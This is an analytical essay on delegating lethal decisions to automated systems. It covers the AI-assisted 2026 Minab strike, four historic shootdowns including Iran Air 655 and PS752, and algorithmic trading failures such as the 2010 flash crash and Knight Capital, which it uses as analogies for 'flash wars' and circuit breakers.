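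In the autumn, reporting focused more on the software. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly cited reliance on Palantir's system, outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

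These accounts are compatible. Analysts could have recorded the building incorrectly years earlier, software could have used that record to recommend the building as a target, and hurried reviewers could have trusted the recommendation, which would be automation bias. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell how much the recommendation influenced the reviewers.

Analysts had about ten years to correct the entry, so the speed of the campaign cannot explain why it was wrong. Haste probably mattered more later, when staff were compiling targets. Officials told Bloomberg that Trump had asked for an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left less time for that work. This quick strategic decision put pressure on the tactical staff.

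A proper check would have fit within the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target with recent images and public maps, checking 1,000 targets takes 167 hours of work, or little more than eight hours for 20 analysts. AI could make such checks even quicker. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

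News of the mistake also did not reach the people planning further strikes in time. Iranian media began reporting at 1:47 p.m. that bombs had hit a girls' school, and more strikes hit the site at about 2:30. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, argues that US forces had a chance to reassess in between. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools to include features that would prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

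Death tolls differ because they come from different dates and count different people.

| Deaths | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 156 | Everyone confirmed dead: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 35 adults and an unborn child | O'Connor |
| 157 | All deaths, as counted by a UN fact-finding mission | EconoTimes |
| 123 | Children only, probably the 120 plus three whose remains searchers had not found | IBTimes UK |
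| At least 175 | All deaths, an early figure from March | The Intercept |
| 182 | 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Iranian state media | The New Arab |

The inquiry has moved much more slowly than the strikes. The Associated Press (2026) quoted an official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, but an official said that it then had to look into failures going back years. By July, members of Congress were demanding the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. As of November 26, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

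### Who makes the final decision

On March 11, two weeks into the war, Admiral Cooper publicly responded to worries about AI by saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper also said AI could reduce some processes from hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop noted that Cooper named no particular system. In April Cooper repeated that people were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

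None of the reporting on Minab contradicts this. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's command, believes that a human made the final decision there too. But the assurance covers only who approved a strike, not how long that person had, what they could see besides the recommendation, or whether they could realistically have refused.

Lack of time alone may not have been the problem on most days. With ten officers on duty around the clock, an officer could have spent more than 14 minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 approvals. Reviewers had a day or more for planned targets. Feldstein's warning that operators get too little time to review intelligence applies better to the 4,000 dynamic targets, because a target such as a launcher may be gone in half an hour. Neither Cooper nor Caine has said how many people approved those strikes or how long they took.

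At Minab the reviewers apparently had time, but they still made the wrong decision because the file they reviewed was wrong. A person who approves a target makes the last decision in a long series, after software or other analysts have selected, located and ranked it. To catch an earlier error, that person needs a separate source of information and permission to delay the strike.

Israel's targeting in Gaza was a more extreme case of the same arrangement. Its forces used Lavender to nominate people and another system, Gospel, to nominate buildings, and officers formally approved the strikes. Analysts reportedly had 20 seconds for each of Lavender's targets, which gave them little chance of finding a mistake in the data. The supply of targets did not end that war quickly either. Israel and Hamas fought for two years before the ceasefire of October 2025.

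## Four shootdowns with consequences beyond the battle

An air-defense crew may have only minutes or seconds to decide whether to fire on an approaching aircraft. No government can meet in that time, so governments make much of the decision beforehand by writing rules of engagement and delegating the authority to fire to a captain, a pilot or a missile crew.

Krulak and Johnson both warned that a junior commander's quick decision can have consequences the government did not choose. Between 1988 and 2026, an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, Turkey shot down a Russian bomber, an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner, and Kuwaiti forces shot down three American fighters. Some of the governments involved were still dealing with the results years later.

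### USS *Stark* and the rules that followed

In May 1987 the American frigate *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy’s Mission*, the crew spotted an Iraqi jet nine minutes before it fired an Exocet missile, which hit the ship two minutes later. The captain, Glenn Brindel, had not defended the ship. The attack, which Iraq made by mistake, killed 37 sailors, and the Navy forced Brindel out.

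Washington then revised its rules for the Gulf. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), commanders no longer had to wait for someone to shoot at them, and they had a clear duty to protect their ships when another force showed hostile intent. They had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile, unless it showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act, so a captain could fire on an unidentified aircraft because of how it behaved. The regional task force also told its ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

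The rules loosened again after American and Iranian forces fought on April 18, 1988. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), President Ronald Reagan let Navy ships attack Iranian warships they caught attacking neutral merchant ships. Before that, American ships could fire only to defend themselves. The change gave American captains more reason to approach Iranian gunboats, though it did not concern aircraft.

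### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. It carried Aegis, a combat system that uses a powerful radar to track many aircraft at once. Its captain, Will Rogers, had followed the boats into Iranian waters after one fired on his helicopter. Cox writes that Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from another ship, did not know where the cruiser was when he allowed Rogers to fire on the boats.

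Four minutes after the cruiser opened fire, an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iran's air force. Times below are Iranian local time.

| Time | The airliner | The *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Takes off | Radar detects it 87 km away |
| 10:19 to 10:20 | Climbs in its assigned air corridor | Radio warnings begin; the crew labels it an F-14 fighter; a gun jams |
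| 10:21 | 52 km away | Rogers tells Less he will fire at 37 km; Less agrees but wants more warnings |
| 10:22 | Passes 37 km, climbing through 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 29 km away | A last warning goes out; Rogers decides to fire |
| 10:24:05 | Still climbing | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 13,500 feet up, about 15 km away | Two missiles hit |

All 290 people on board died. The crew had seven minutes between first radar contact and firing, but Rogers heard of a possible threat only about four minutes before he fired. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within about 18 kilometers. Until then Rogers had focused mostly on the gunboats.

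Rogers had authority to fire on his own, but he asked Less anyway and seems to have had an answer within a minute. Less approved an attack on what Rogers had described as an F-14. The consultation was a weak safeguard because Less had little to check the report against. The data link that would have given his flagship the other ships' radar picture was not working, and the airline schedules aboard were in the operations office, not in the room where he was following the fight.

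The radar data was accurate. The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing steadily from takeoff, but in the last minute before the ship fired, a sailor began to report that the aircraft was descending toward it. The officer advising Rogers on air defense passed this on without checking the altitude on his console. The large screens that Rogers watched could not display altitude in real time. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led the sailor, who was already sure that the aircraft was an attacking F-14, to misperceive data that did not fit that belief.

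Cox gives another explanation, in which software played a part. The Aegis computer had merged the cruiser's track of the airliner with one from a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, and kept the frigate's track number. It then gave the cruiser's old number to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman that was descending toward an aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about the old number, the crew truthfully answered that the aircraft was descending. The 1988 inquiry could not reconcile the sailor's reports with the recordings.

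The F-14 label had a similar origin. The crew picked up a military identification signal, probably from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and matched it to the airliner. The operator had to move the receiver's search window by hand to follow an aircraft, and may have left it over the airfield. A sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule but missed it. The room was dark, the schedule used another time zone, and the plane had left 27 minutes late.

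The aircraft's silence was weak evidence of hostile intent, because several of the warnings could not have shown whether it was an airliner or an attacker. The crew made some calls on a military frequency that airliners did not normally answer. It also aimed the cruiser's fire-control radar at the aircraft, which would alarm a fighter pilot, but airliners usually cannot detect such a beam. Calls on the civilian distress frequency might have reached the pilot, though Navy warnings at the time did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The cruiser could not quickly switch to an air traffic controller's frequency, because ships in the Gulf had only one radio for the civilian band and changing its preset channels could take an hour.

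Reviewers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired even without the false altitude and the F-14 label, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was heading for his ship during a battle and not answering. Crist also defended the decision but thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

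USS *Sides* provides the best evidence that a crew could have recognized the airliner in time. Its captain, David Carlson, had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. He saw it climbing steadily, detected no fighter radar, and decided it was a civilian plane. But he assumed Rogers had better information from the cruiser's superior radar, so he kept his conclusion to himself.

The Navy punished nobody and gave Rogers a medal at the end of his tour. Crowe said publicly that the cruiser had been in international waters, but later admitted this was wrong. Iranian officials still call the attack deliberate. Two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. The shootdown may have strengthened the case for a ceasefire among leaders who feared a larger American role, but Iran had also been losing on land for months. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million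 to the families of the Iranian victims.

### The Russian bomber over the Turkish border, 2015

Turkey also loosened its rules after losing people. On June 22, 2012, Syria shot down a Turkish reconnaissance jet and killed both pilots. Turkey said the jet had been in international airspace, and Syria said it had been in Syrian airspace. Turkey's new rules provided for an immediate response to air or ground threats on the border, according to Daily Sabah, a newspaper close to the Turkish government.

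Russia began bombing in Syria on September 30, 2015, and its aircraft crossed into Turkey on October 3 and 4. Turkish fighters intercepted them and turned them back, and Russian officials apologized. On October 5 Prime Minister Ahmet Davutoglu said that Turkey's rules of engagement applied to aircraft from Syria, Russia or anywhere else, and that the military had clear instructions to respond even to a bird. The International Crisis Group's *An Alarming New Escalation in the Syria War* (2015) quotes the statement in its same-day analysis of the shootdown that followed.

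On November 24 two Turkish F-16s on patrol intercepted a Russian Su-24 bomber at the Syrian border. Turkey says it gave ten warnings in five minutes before shooting the plane down. The bomber crashed close to the border, and fighters on the ground killed one of its two crew members as he parachuted down. Turkey told the UN Security Council that the bomber had been in Turkish airspace for 17 seconds. President Vladimir Putin said it had been a kilometer inside Syria and had never left Syrian airspace. Daily Sabah reports that NATO confirmed the Turkish account.

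The two Turkish figures are consistent only if the warnings began before the bomber crossed the border. Ten calls spread evenly over five minutes would come every 30 seconds, so no more than one would fall within a 17-second incursion. At 900 kilometers an hour, the bomber would have covered little more than four kilometers in that time. The Turkish military had several minutes to watch it approach, but hardly any time to consult anyone once it crossed.

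Davutoglu's government had made the important decision at least 50 days earlier, when it publicly applied the rules to Russian aircraft. It knew then that they were operating near the border and had already crossed it twice. Neither Daily Sabah nor Crisis Group identifies who gave the final permission to fire or says when, if ever, the pilots were authorized to decide for themselves. The F-16 crews may have fired on their own judgment or on an order from the ground, but in both cases they were carrying out the policy that the prime minister had announced.

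Encounters under the same rules ended differently. In October, Turkish pilots had escorted Russian jets out instead of firing. Turkey had also shot at a Syrian helicopter in May 2015 and shot down an unidentified drone in October, but neither caused a crisis on this scale. Daily Sabah writes that the pilots had not identified the warplane in November. If so, they could not have considered the consequences of shooting down a Russian plane, though Davutoglu had already declared that nationality made no difference.

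Putin called the attack a stab in the back and promised serious consequences. His foreign minister canceled a trip to Turkey, and Russia then imposed sanctions on Turkish food exports, charter flights and visa-free travel. These measures hurt because the two economies depended on each other. Crisis Group noted that Turkey got two thirds of its natural gas from Russia and earned a lot from Russian tourists. Relations began to recover only after Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, expressed regret in June 2016, seven months after the shootdown.

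### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

At about 2 a.m. on January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected an American counterattack and put its air defenses on their highest alert. A mobile Revolutionary Guards unit armed with Tor-M1 missiles stood west of Tehran, near the flight paths of the city's international airport, which stayed open.

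The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gives the following timeline in local time, relying on Iran's reports for the operator's actions.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:55 | The airliner gets clearance to start its engines, after a request to the military |
| 06:12 | It takes off for Kyiv |
| 06:13:56 | The missile operator takes it for an incoming cruise missile |
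| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it to the coordination center |
| 06:14:39 | He fires without having received an answer |
| 06:15:09 | He fires again |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner crashes, killing all 176 people on board |

The operator fired 43 seconds after misidentifying the Ukrainian airliner and 20 seconds after trying to report it. According to Iran, he had no authority to fire. Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* describes a standing order to hold fire unless the coordination center approved. The center had no record of the operator's message.

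Iran says the crew misidentified the plane because they had failed to align the unit with north after moving it. The error was 105 degrees according to Iran's final report and 107 according to an earlier one. A plane climbing away from the airport, to the southeast of the unit, therefore seemed to be coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, accepted parts of this account. Its investigators found the unit's technical specifications consistent with a misalignment and had no information to contradict the claim that the operator lacked approval. They thought Iran had probably moved authority to fire further down the chain of command than usual, but very probably not to a single operator. Fox and Van Themsche (2021), speaking for Canada's air safety board in *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing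 of PS752*, called the explanation plausible but said Iran had provided no evidence for it.

Canada's main objection was that Iran blamed one man for the failures of his superiors. Nine other airliners had left the airport that morning, four of them after the unit moved, by Iran's account. If the operator had followed the same procedure for those planes, he would have discussed them with his commanders, who should have noticed a radar error of 105 degrees. Iran answers that the unit was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off. Canada considers that unlikely during such a high alert. If Iran is right, though, nobody could have noticed the error from the earlier flights.

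Two other criticisms do not depend on that dispute. The military itself had cleared the flight, so people in the chain of command knew that an airliner was about to take off, but that information either did not reach the operator or did not change his decision. Iranian officials suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had blocked his message. Canada found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, which would mean that Iran had built an approval system that failed when it was busiest.

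Iran's leaders also had four hours after the missile launch to close the airspace or warn airlines. They judged the risk of mistaking a plane from the Tehran airport for an enemy to be "low". Closing the airport would have kept the airliner off the operator's screen. The leaders had more time than the operator and a decision that was easier to get right, and the operator had to decide quickly because they had left the airport open.

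For three days Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit the plane. Bulldozers removed wreckage from the crash site within hours. After Iran admitted responsibility, people protested in several Iranian cities, and prosecutors later indicted ten officials without naming them. In 2023 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice.

### Three American fighters over Kuwait, 2026

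On March 2, the third morning of the 2026 war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), released the same day, gave the time as 7:03 a.m. in Kuwait and attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which were then responding to Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM also announced an investigation.

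The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter might be responsible for the friendly fire, citing three people familiar with the early findings, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Many people, however, took "air defenses" to mean missiles fired from the ground. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, published after the Journal's report, discussed the software in a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, which it described as the general suspect.

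A video that appeared on March 6 supports the second version. It seems to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes the video as apparently genuine but unconfirmed, and says the Kuwaiti pilot probably used short-range, heat-seeking missiles. A former F/A-18 pilot told the site that one accidental launch was conceivable but three were not. He could imagine a ground controller directing the pilot to the wrong aircraft, but found even that hard to believe.

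In June, three men told Iranian state television that they had bombed an American base in Kuwait on the morning of the shootdowns, flying two old F-5 jets below 50 feet, and that their raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting at the Americans. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) still described the report of a single Kuwaiti fighter as uncorroborated.

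In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which includes reports from September, cites only CENTCOM's statement that friendly fire destroyed the planes. On December 6, Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) again attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses. More than nine months after the incident, neither government had published findings.

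It is therefore impossible to give a minute-by-minute account, or to say who had authority to fire and what Kuwaiti commanders knew. The political damage was small. Kuwait acknowledged the mistake on the first day, and CENTCOM thanked Kuwaiti forces for their support. It surely helped that all six aircrew survived and that the same enemy was attacking both countries.

American forces made a similar mistake on December 4, when one of their aircraft caused the loss of an American F-16 during Iranian drone and missile attacks near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected safely. Two days later the Pentagon said it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

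### Authority and information

| Case | Time to decide | Who could authorize the shot | What higher command knew | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | 7 minutes for the crew, about 4 for the captain | The captain, who also asked his admiral | What the captain told the admiral | Lasting Iranian distrust; compensation in 1996 |
| Su-24 | 5 minutes of warnings, 17 seconds of incursion | The government, in advance; the last step is unclear | Russian aircraft had crossed the border before | Seven months of crisis and Russian sanctions |
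| Flight 752 | 43 seconds | The coordination center | The military had cleared the flight | Denial, protests and an international court case |
| F-15Es | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Little visible damage |

Turkey's forces used the authority their government had given them, as it had said they would. If the shootdown was a mistake, the policy was at fault. A better radar or a calmer pilot would not have changed the outcome, but a rule that treated Russian bombers differently from Syrian helicopters might have.

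Rogers also had the authority to attack, but he acted on a false picture of the situation. Requiring the admiral's consent would not have helped, since Rogers had it. Admiral Less could have prevented the attack only if he had information of his own, such as from a working data link or an officer with the airline schedule. The information that would have corrected the picture was on the cruiser's own consoles and known to Carlson.

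By Iran's account, the Iranian operator needed someone else's approval to fire. The approval step would have been valuable, because the military had already cleared the plane he mistook for a missile. But the step depended on a communications link, and when the link failed he fired without a reply, although his orders were to hold fire in that case.

Approval from above thus prevents errors only when the person giving it knows something the crew doesn't. Otherwise it adds delay and spreads blame. In all three of the better-documented cases, leaders also made slower decisions that left the crews in a difficult position. Washington sent a cruiser designed for the open ocean into the Gulf over the objections of the Navy's top admiral, mainly because it feared Iranian shore-based missiles. There the cruiser fought close to an airfield, so the crew lost much of the warning time that its long-range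 radar should have given them.

### What the cases imply for automated engagement

Modern AI did not cause any of the three documented shootdowns, and no published evidence connects it with the losses over Kuwait. In 1988 a Navy officer told the Los Angeles Times that Aegis was entirely automatic except for identifying aircraft, which is the step the crew got wrong. Software that read the altitude directly from the radar would not have reported the airliner's climb as a descent. It could also have compared the track with the air corridor and the civilian identification signal that the airliner sent throughout the flight.

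But the result would have depended on the rule people gave it. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 37 kilometers if the aircraft didn't turn away. When it reached that point, he waited because he had detected none of the radar signals he expected from an attacking fighter. A machine that applied his announced rule would have destroyed the airliner about a minute and a half earlier. Crowe's defense of Rogers raises the same problem, since a program told to treat every silent, approaching aircraft from Iran as hostile would have classified the airliner as hostile even with perfect data.

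In the Iranian case, a machine would have had the same misaligned radar. It might have detected the error by comparing earlier airliners on its screen with known flight paths, if the unit was switched on when they passed. Engineers could also have built the launcher so that it would not fire without a code from the coordination center. That would have saved Flight 752, but it would also have left the unit unable to fire if the link had failed during a real attack, which is why armed forces give crews authority to fire alone.

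Automation helps least in a case like the Turkish one. A system that enforced the border without error would have shot down the Su-24, and perhaps also the Russian jets that Turkish pilots turned back in October. A programmer could write an exception for Russian aircraft only if the government had decided it wanted one and the system could recognize them.

The Kuwaiti case can't yet support either side. If a pilot fired at planes he could see, it is evidence of human error in a confused battle. In 1994, American fighter pilots misidentified two American helicopters by sight over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people. If a controller or a computer had already marked the F-15Es as hostile, the Kuwaiti case would be stronger evidence of automation bias. Four shootdowns are also too few to compare the error rates of people and machines.

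### The cost of waiting

A defender of pre-delegation would object that these cases are famous because they went wrong. In the month before the *Vincennes* fired, Navy ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. Only two of those challenges were to airliners, and nearly all ended without a shot. In the same week as the losses over Kuwait, a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers on their way to attack Al Udeid Air Base, and no comparable dispute followed. Most delegated engagements have no strategic effect, and the record of delegation would look much better if it included them all instead of only four disasters.

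Waiting can also be fatal. The *Stark* had nine minutes before the Iraqi jet fired, two more than the *Vincennes* had before it fired, and 37 people died because the *Stark*'s captain held fire. Crowe estimated that the aircraft approaching Rogers was covering nine to eleven kilometers a minute. At that speed, a real attacker would have reached the ship if Rogers had taken two more minutes to ask Washington.

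How sure a captain should be depends on what each mistake would cost. If the only possibilities are an attacker that will kill A people and an airliner carrying B people, and the captain counts all lives equally, he should fire when the probability of an attack is greater than

B/(A + B)

If A is the *Stark*'s 37 deaths and B is the airliner's 290, the captain should be at least 89 percent sure before he fires. If the attack would kill 350 sailors, 45 percent is enough. Navies expect captains to put their own crews first, which lowers the threshold further. Career incentives lower it too, because other captains could hardly miss that the Navy drove out the captain who had waited and decorated the one who had fired. In 1988 a senior defense official told the Los Angeles Times that the Navy had been right to treat the two men this way.

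The attack on the *Stark* is a reason not to require distant approval for every shot, but it does not justify every rule that pre-delegates the decision to fire. As far as the published accounts show, the Su-24 was not about to attack anyone in Turkey, so letting it leave after 17 seconds would have done little harm. Pre-delegation is easier to defend when a crew would die waiting for approval than when the aim is to enforce a border.

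Rarity is also less reassuring if faster systems lead to more engagements. If one delegated shot in a thousand causes an international crisis, a country that fires ten times a year can expect one crisis in a century. If software halves that rate but the country fires a thousand times a year, it can expect one every two years. In air defense, the enemy largely determines how often a crew has to decide whether to fire, so the number of engagements may rise only in a large war. But in such a war, governments would have the least time to deal with one crisis before the next.

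## Algorithmic trading as a comparison

Trading firms already divide their work in roughly the way some officers and software makers would like to divide the work of war. A firm's managers decide which markets to trade in, how much money to risk and how large a loss they will accept. Traders and engineers turn those choices into programs. While the market is open, the programs place and cancel orders in fractions of a second, without anyone approving each one.

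The arrangement fits the levels of war fairly well. Setting the firm's aims and its limit on losses is like making a strategic decision, dividing capital among programs is like making an operational one, and placing a single order is like making a tactical one. For the missile battery, the government would set the aims, a general would write the firing rules, and software would attack each radar that met those rules. Most trading days pass without trouble. But in 2010 and 2012, programs in American markets did great damage before the people responsible for them understood what was happening.

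### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The company's staff chose to sell but let an algorithm set the pace. It was programmed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly that completed the order. These details come from a joint report by the US regulators of shares and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length.

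The rule treats heavy trading as a sign of many willing buyers. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If other programs then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000, the algorithm sells 5,400, even though no new buyer has arrived.

Something close to this happened. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the sales for the first nine minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Over the next three minutes they sold what they had bought, and the added volume made the fund's algorithm sell faster. For another minute and a half, these firms mostly traded with one another. By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their morning level, and the price had fallen 5.1 percent in about 13 minutes.

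At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but none could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, more buyers came forward and the price steadied. It rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time the price hit its low. If it completed the order, it sold the other 40,000 in under six minutes, nearly three times as fast as before, while the price rose. So the size of the sale can't explain the crash by itself. The programs' reactions to one another and the disappearance of buyers mattered at least as much.

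The pause covered only futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later canceled those trades.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade and the account behind it. They conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. When the price was about to move, the traders' programs took the last contracts at the old price before slower traders could. This made it riskier for other firms to stand ready to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short automatic pauses, each followed by an orderly reopening.

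### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital's trading programs went wrong without any rival's involvement. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked the work, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

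The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once activated it. In 2005 engineers had moved the counter that the old code used to detect when an order was complete, and they had not retested the code. When the market opened on August 1, the switch turned on the old code, which began sending orders and could not detect when they were complete.

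The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or over $10 million for each minute of the fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

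Knight had some warning. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code, but Knight had not set them up as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Similarly, the alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike reportedly changed nothing because staff could ignore them.

As soon as trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

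The technology team then tried to find the fault while the router was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started running the old code too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its staff were supervising the router throughout and could have limited the loss by disconnecting it before looking for the cause.

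### Order limits, price bands and trading halts

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that block obviously mistaken orders, and orders that would exceed a preset capital limit, before they reach the market. These controls work at the same speed as the program they restrain. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them sufficient, without considering that the router might malfunction. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

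Exchanges also limit how far a single stock's price can move before trading pauses. If a large company's shares have averaged $25 over the past five minutes, exchanges accept trades only between $23.75 and $26.25. If an order at either limit is not filled or cancelled within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 occasions on which a share reached the edge of its price band, and 10,763 pauses, 22.5 percent more than in 2024. In about nine cases out of ten, the 15 seconds were enough to avoid a pause. The committee sees no need to adjust the bands, but it consists of the exchanges and the brokers' own regulator, and it compares 2025 only with earlier years, not with a market without bands. The bands also did not apply at night. Exchanges planned to start overnight trading in December 2026,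 and in May the committee was about to propose night-time bands.

American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, they close for the day. They stopped trading at the 7 percent threshold four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

| Date in 2020 | Start of halt | Fall by the end of the day |
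|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges wrote it with advisers from large trading firms, so they were assessing their own system. On three of the four days, the market still closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

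South Korea's exchange has halted trading even more often. It stops trading for 20 minutes when its main index, the KOSPI, falls 8 percent. It did this on July 28, 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), and again the next day, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The halt on November 6 was the tenth of the year, by the count in The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). By November 23 the index was almost a third lower than when trading stopped on July 28.

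Investors were selling because they doubted that heavy spending on AI would continue or pay off, among other worries, and a 20-minute break gave them no reason to change their minds. A pause can end a fall caused by programs reacting to one another, as it did in Chicago in 2010, but it can't do much when people have decided to sell. Similarly, a pause in a war might stop an accidental exchange of fire but not an invasion that a government has decided on.

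The Korean exchange also has a milder measure. If index futures stay down by at least 5 percent for a minute, it suspends program trading for five minutes but lets other trading continue. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported that the exchange did this on November 23 for the second session in a row.

### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, has done most to apply these events to war. He uses the term "flash war" for a war that automated systems escalate before people can intervene. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have. In his later book *Four Battlegrounds*, he accepts that people may still choose whether to start a war, but warns that they could lose the ability to control its escalation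 or end it when they want. He thought this unlikely in the near or medium term, though AI has advanced a great deal since.

The analogy is strongest on how rival programs interact. Suppose that two countries have automated batteries along a border, and that each fires r shots for every shot it receives. After one mistaken shot, the number of shots in the nth reply is

N = r^n

If r is 2 and each reply takes five seconds, the tenth reply comes after 50 seconds and contains 1,024 shots. If r is one half, the exchange soon dies out. Each country knows its own rule but not the other's, and two rules that seem moderate separately can multiply to more than 1. Trading firms also keep their programs secret, but they trade in the same market every day, whereas armies may not see how their systems interact until they are fighting.

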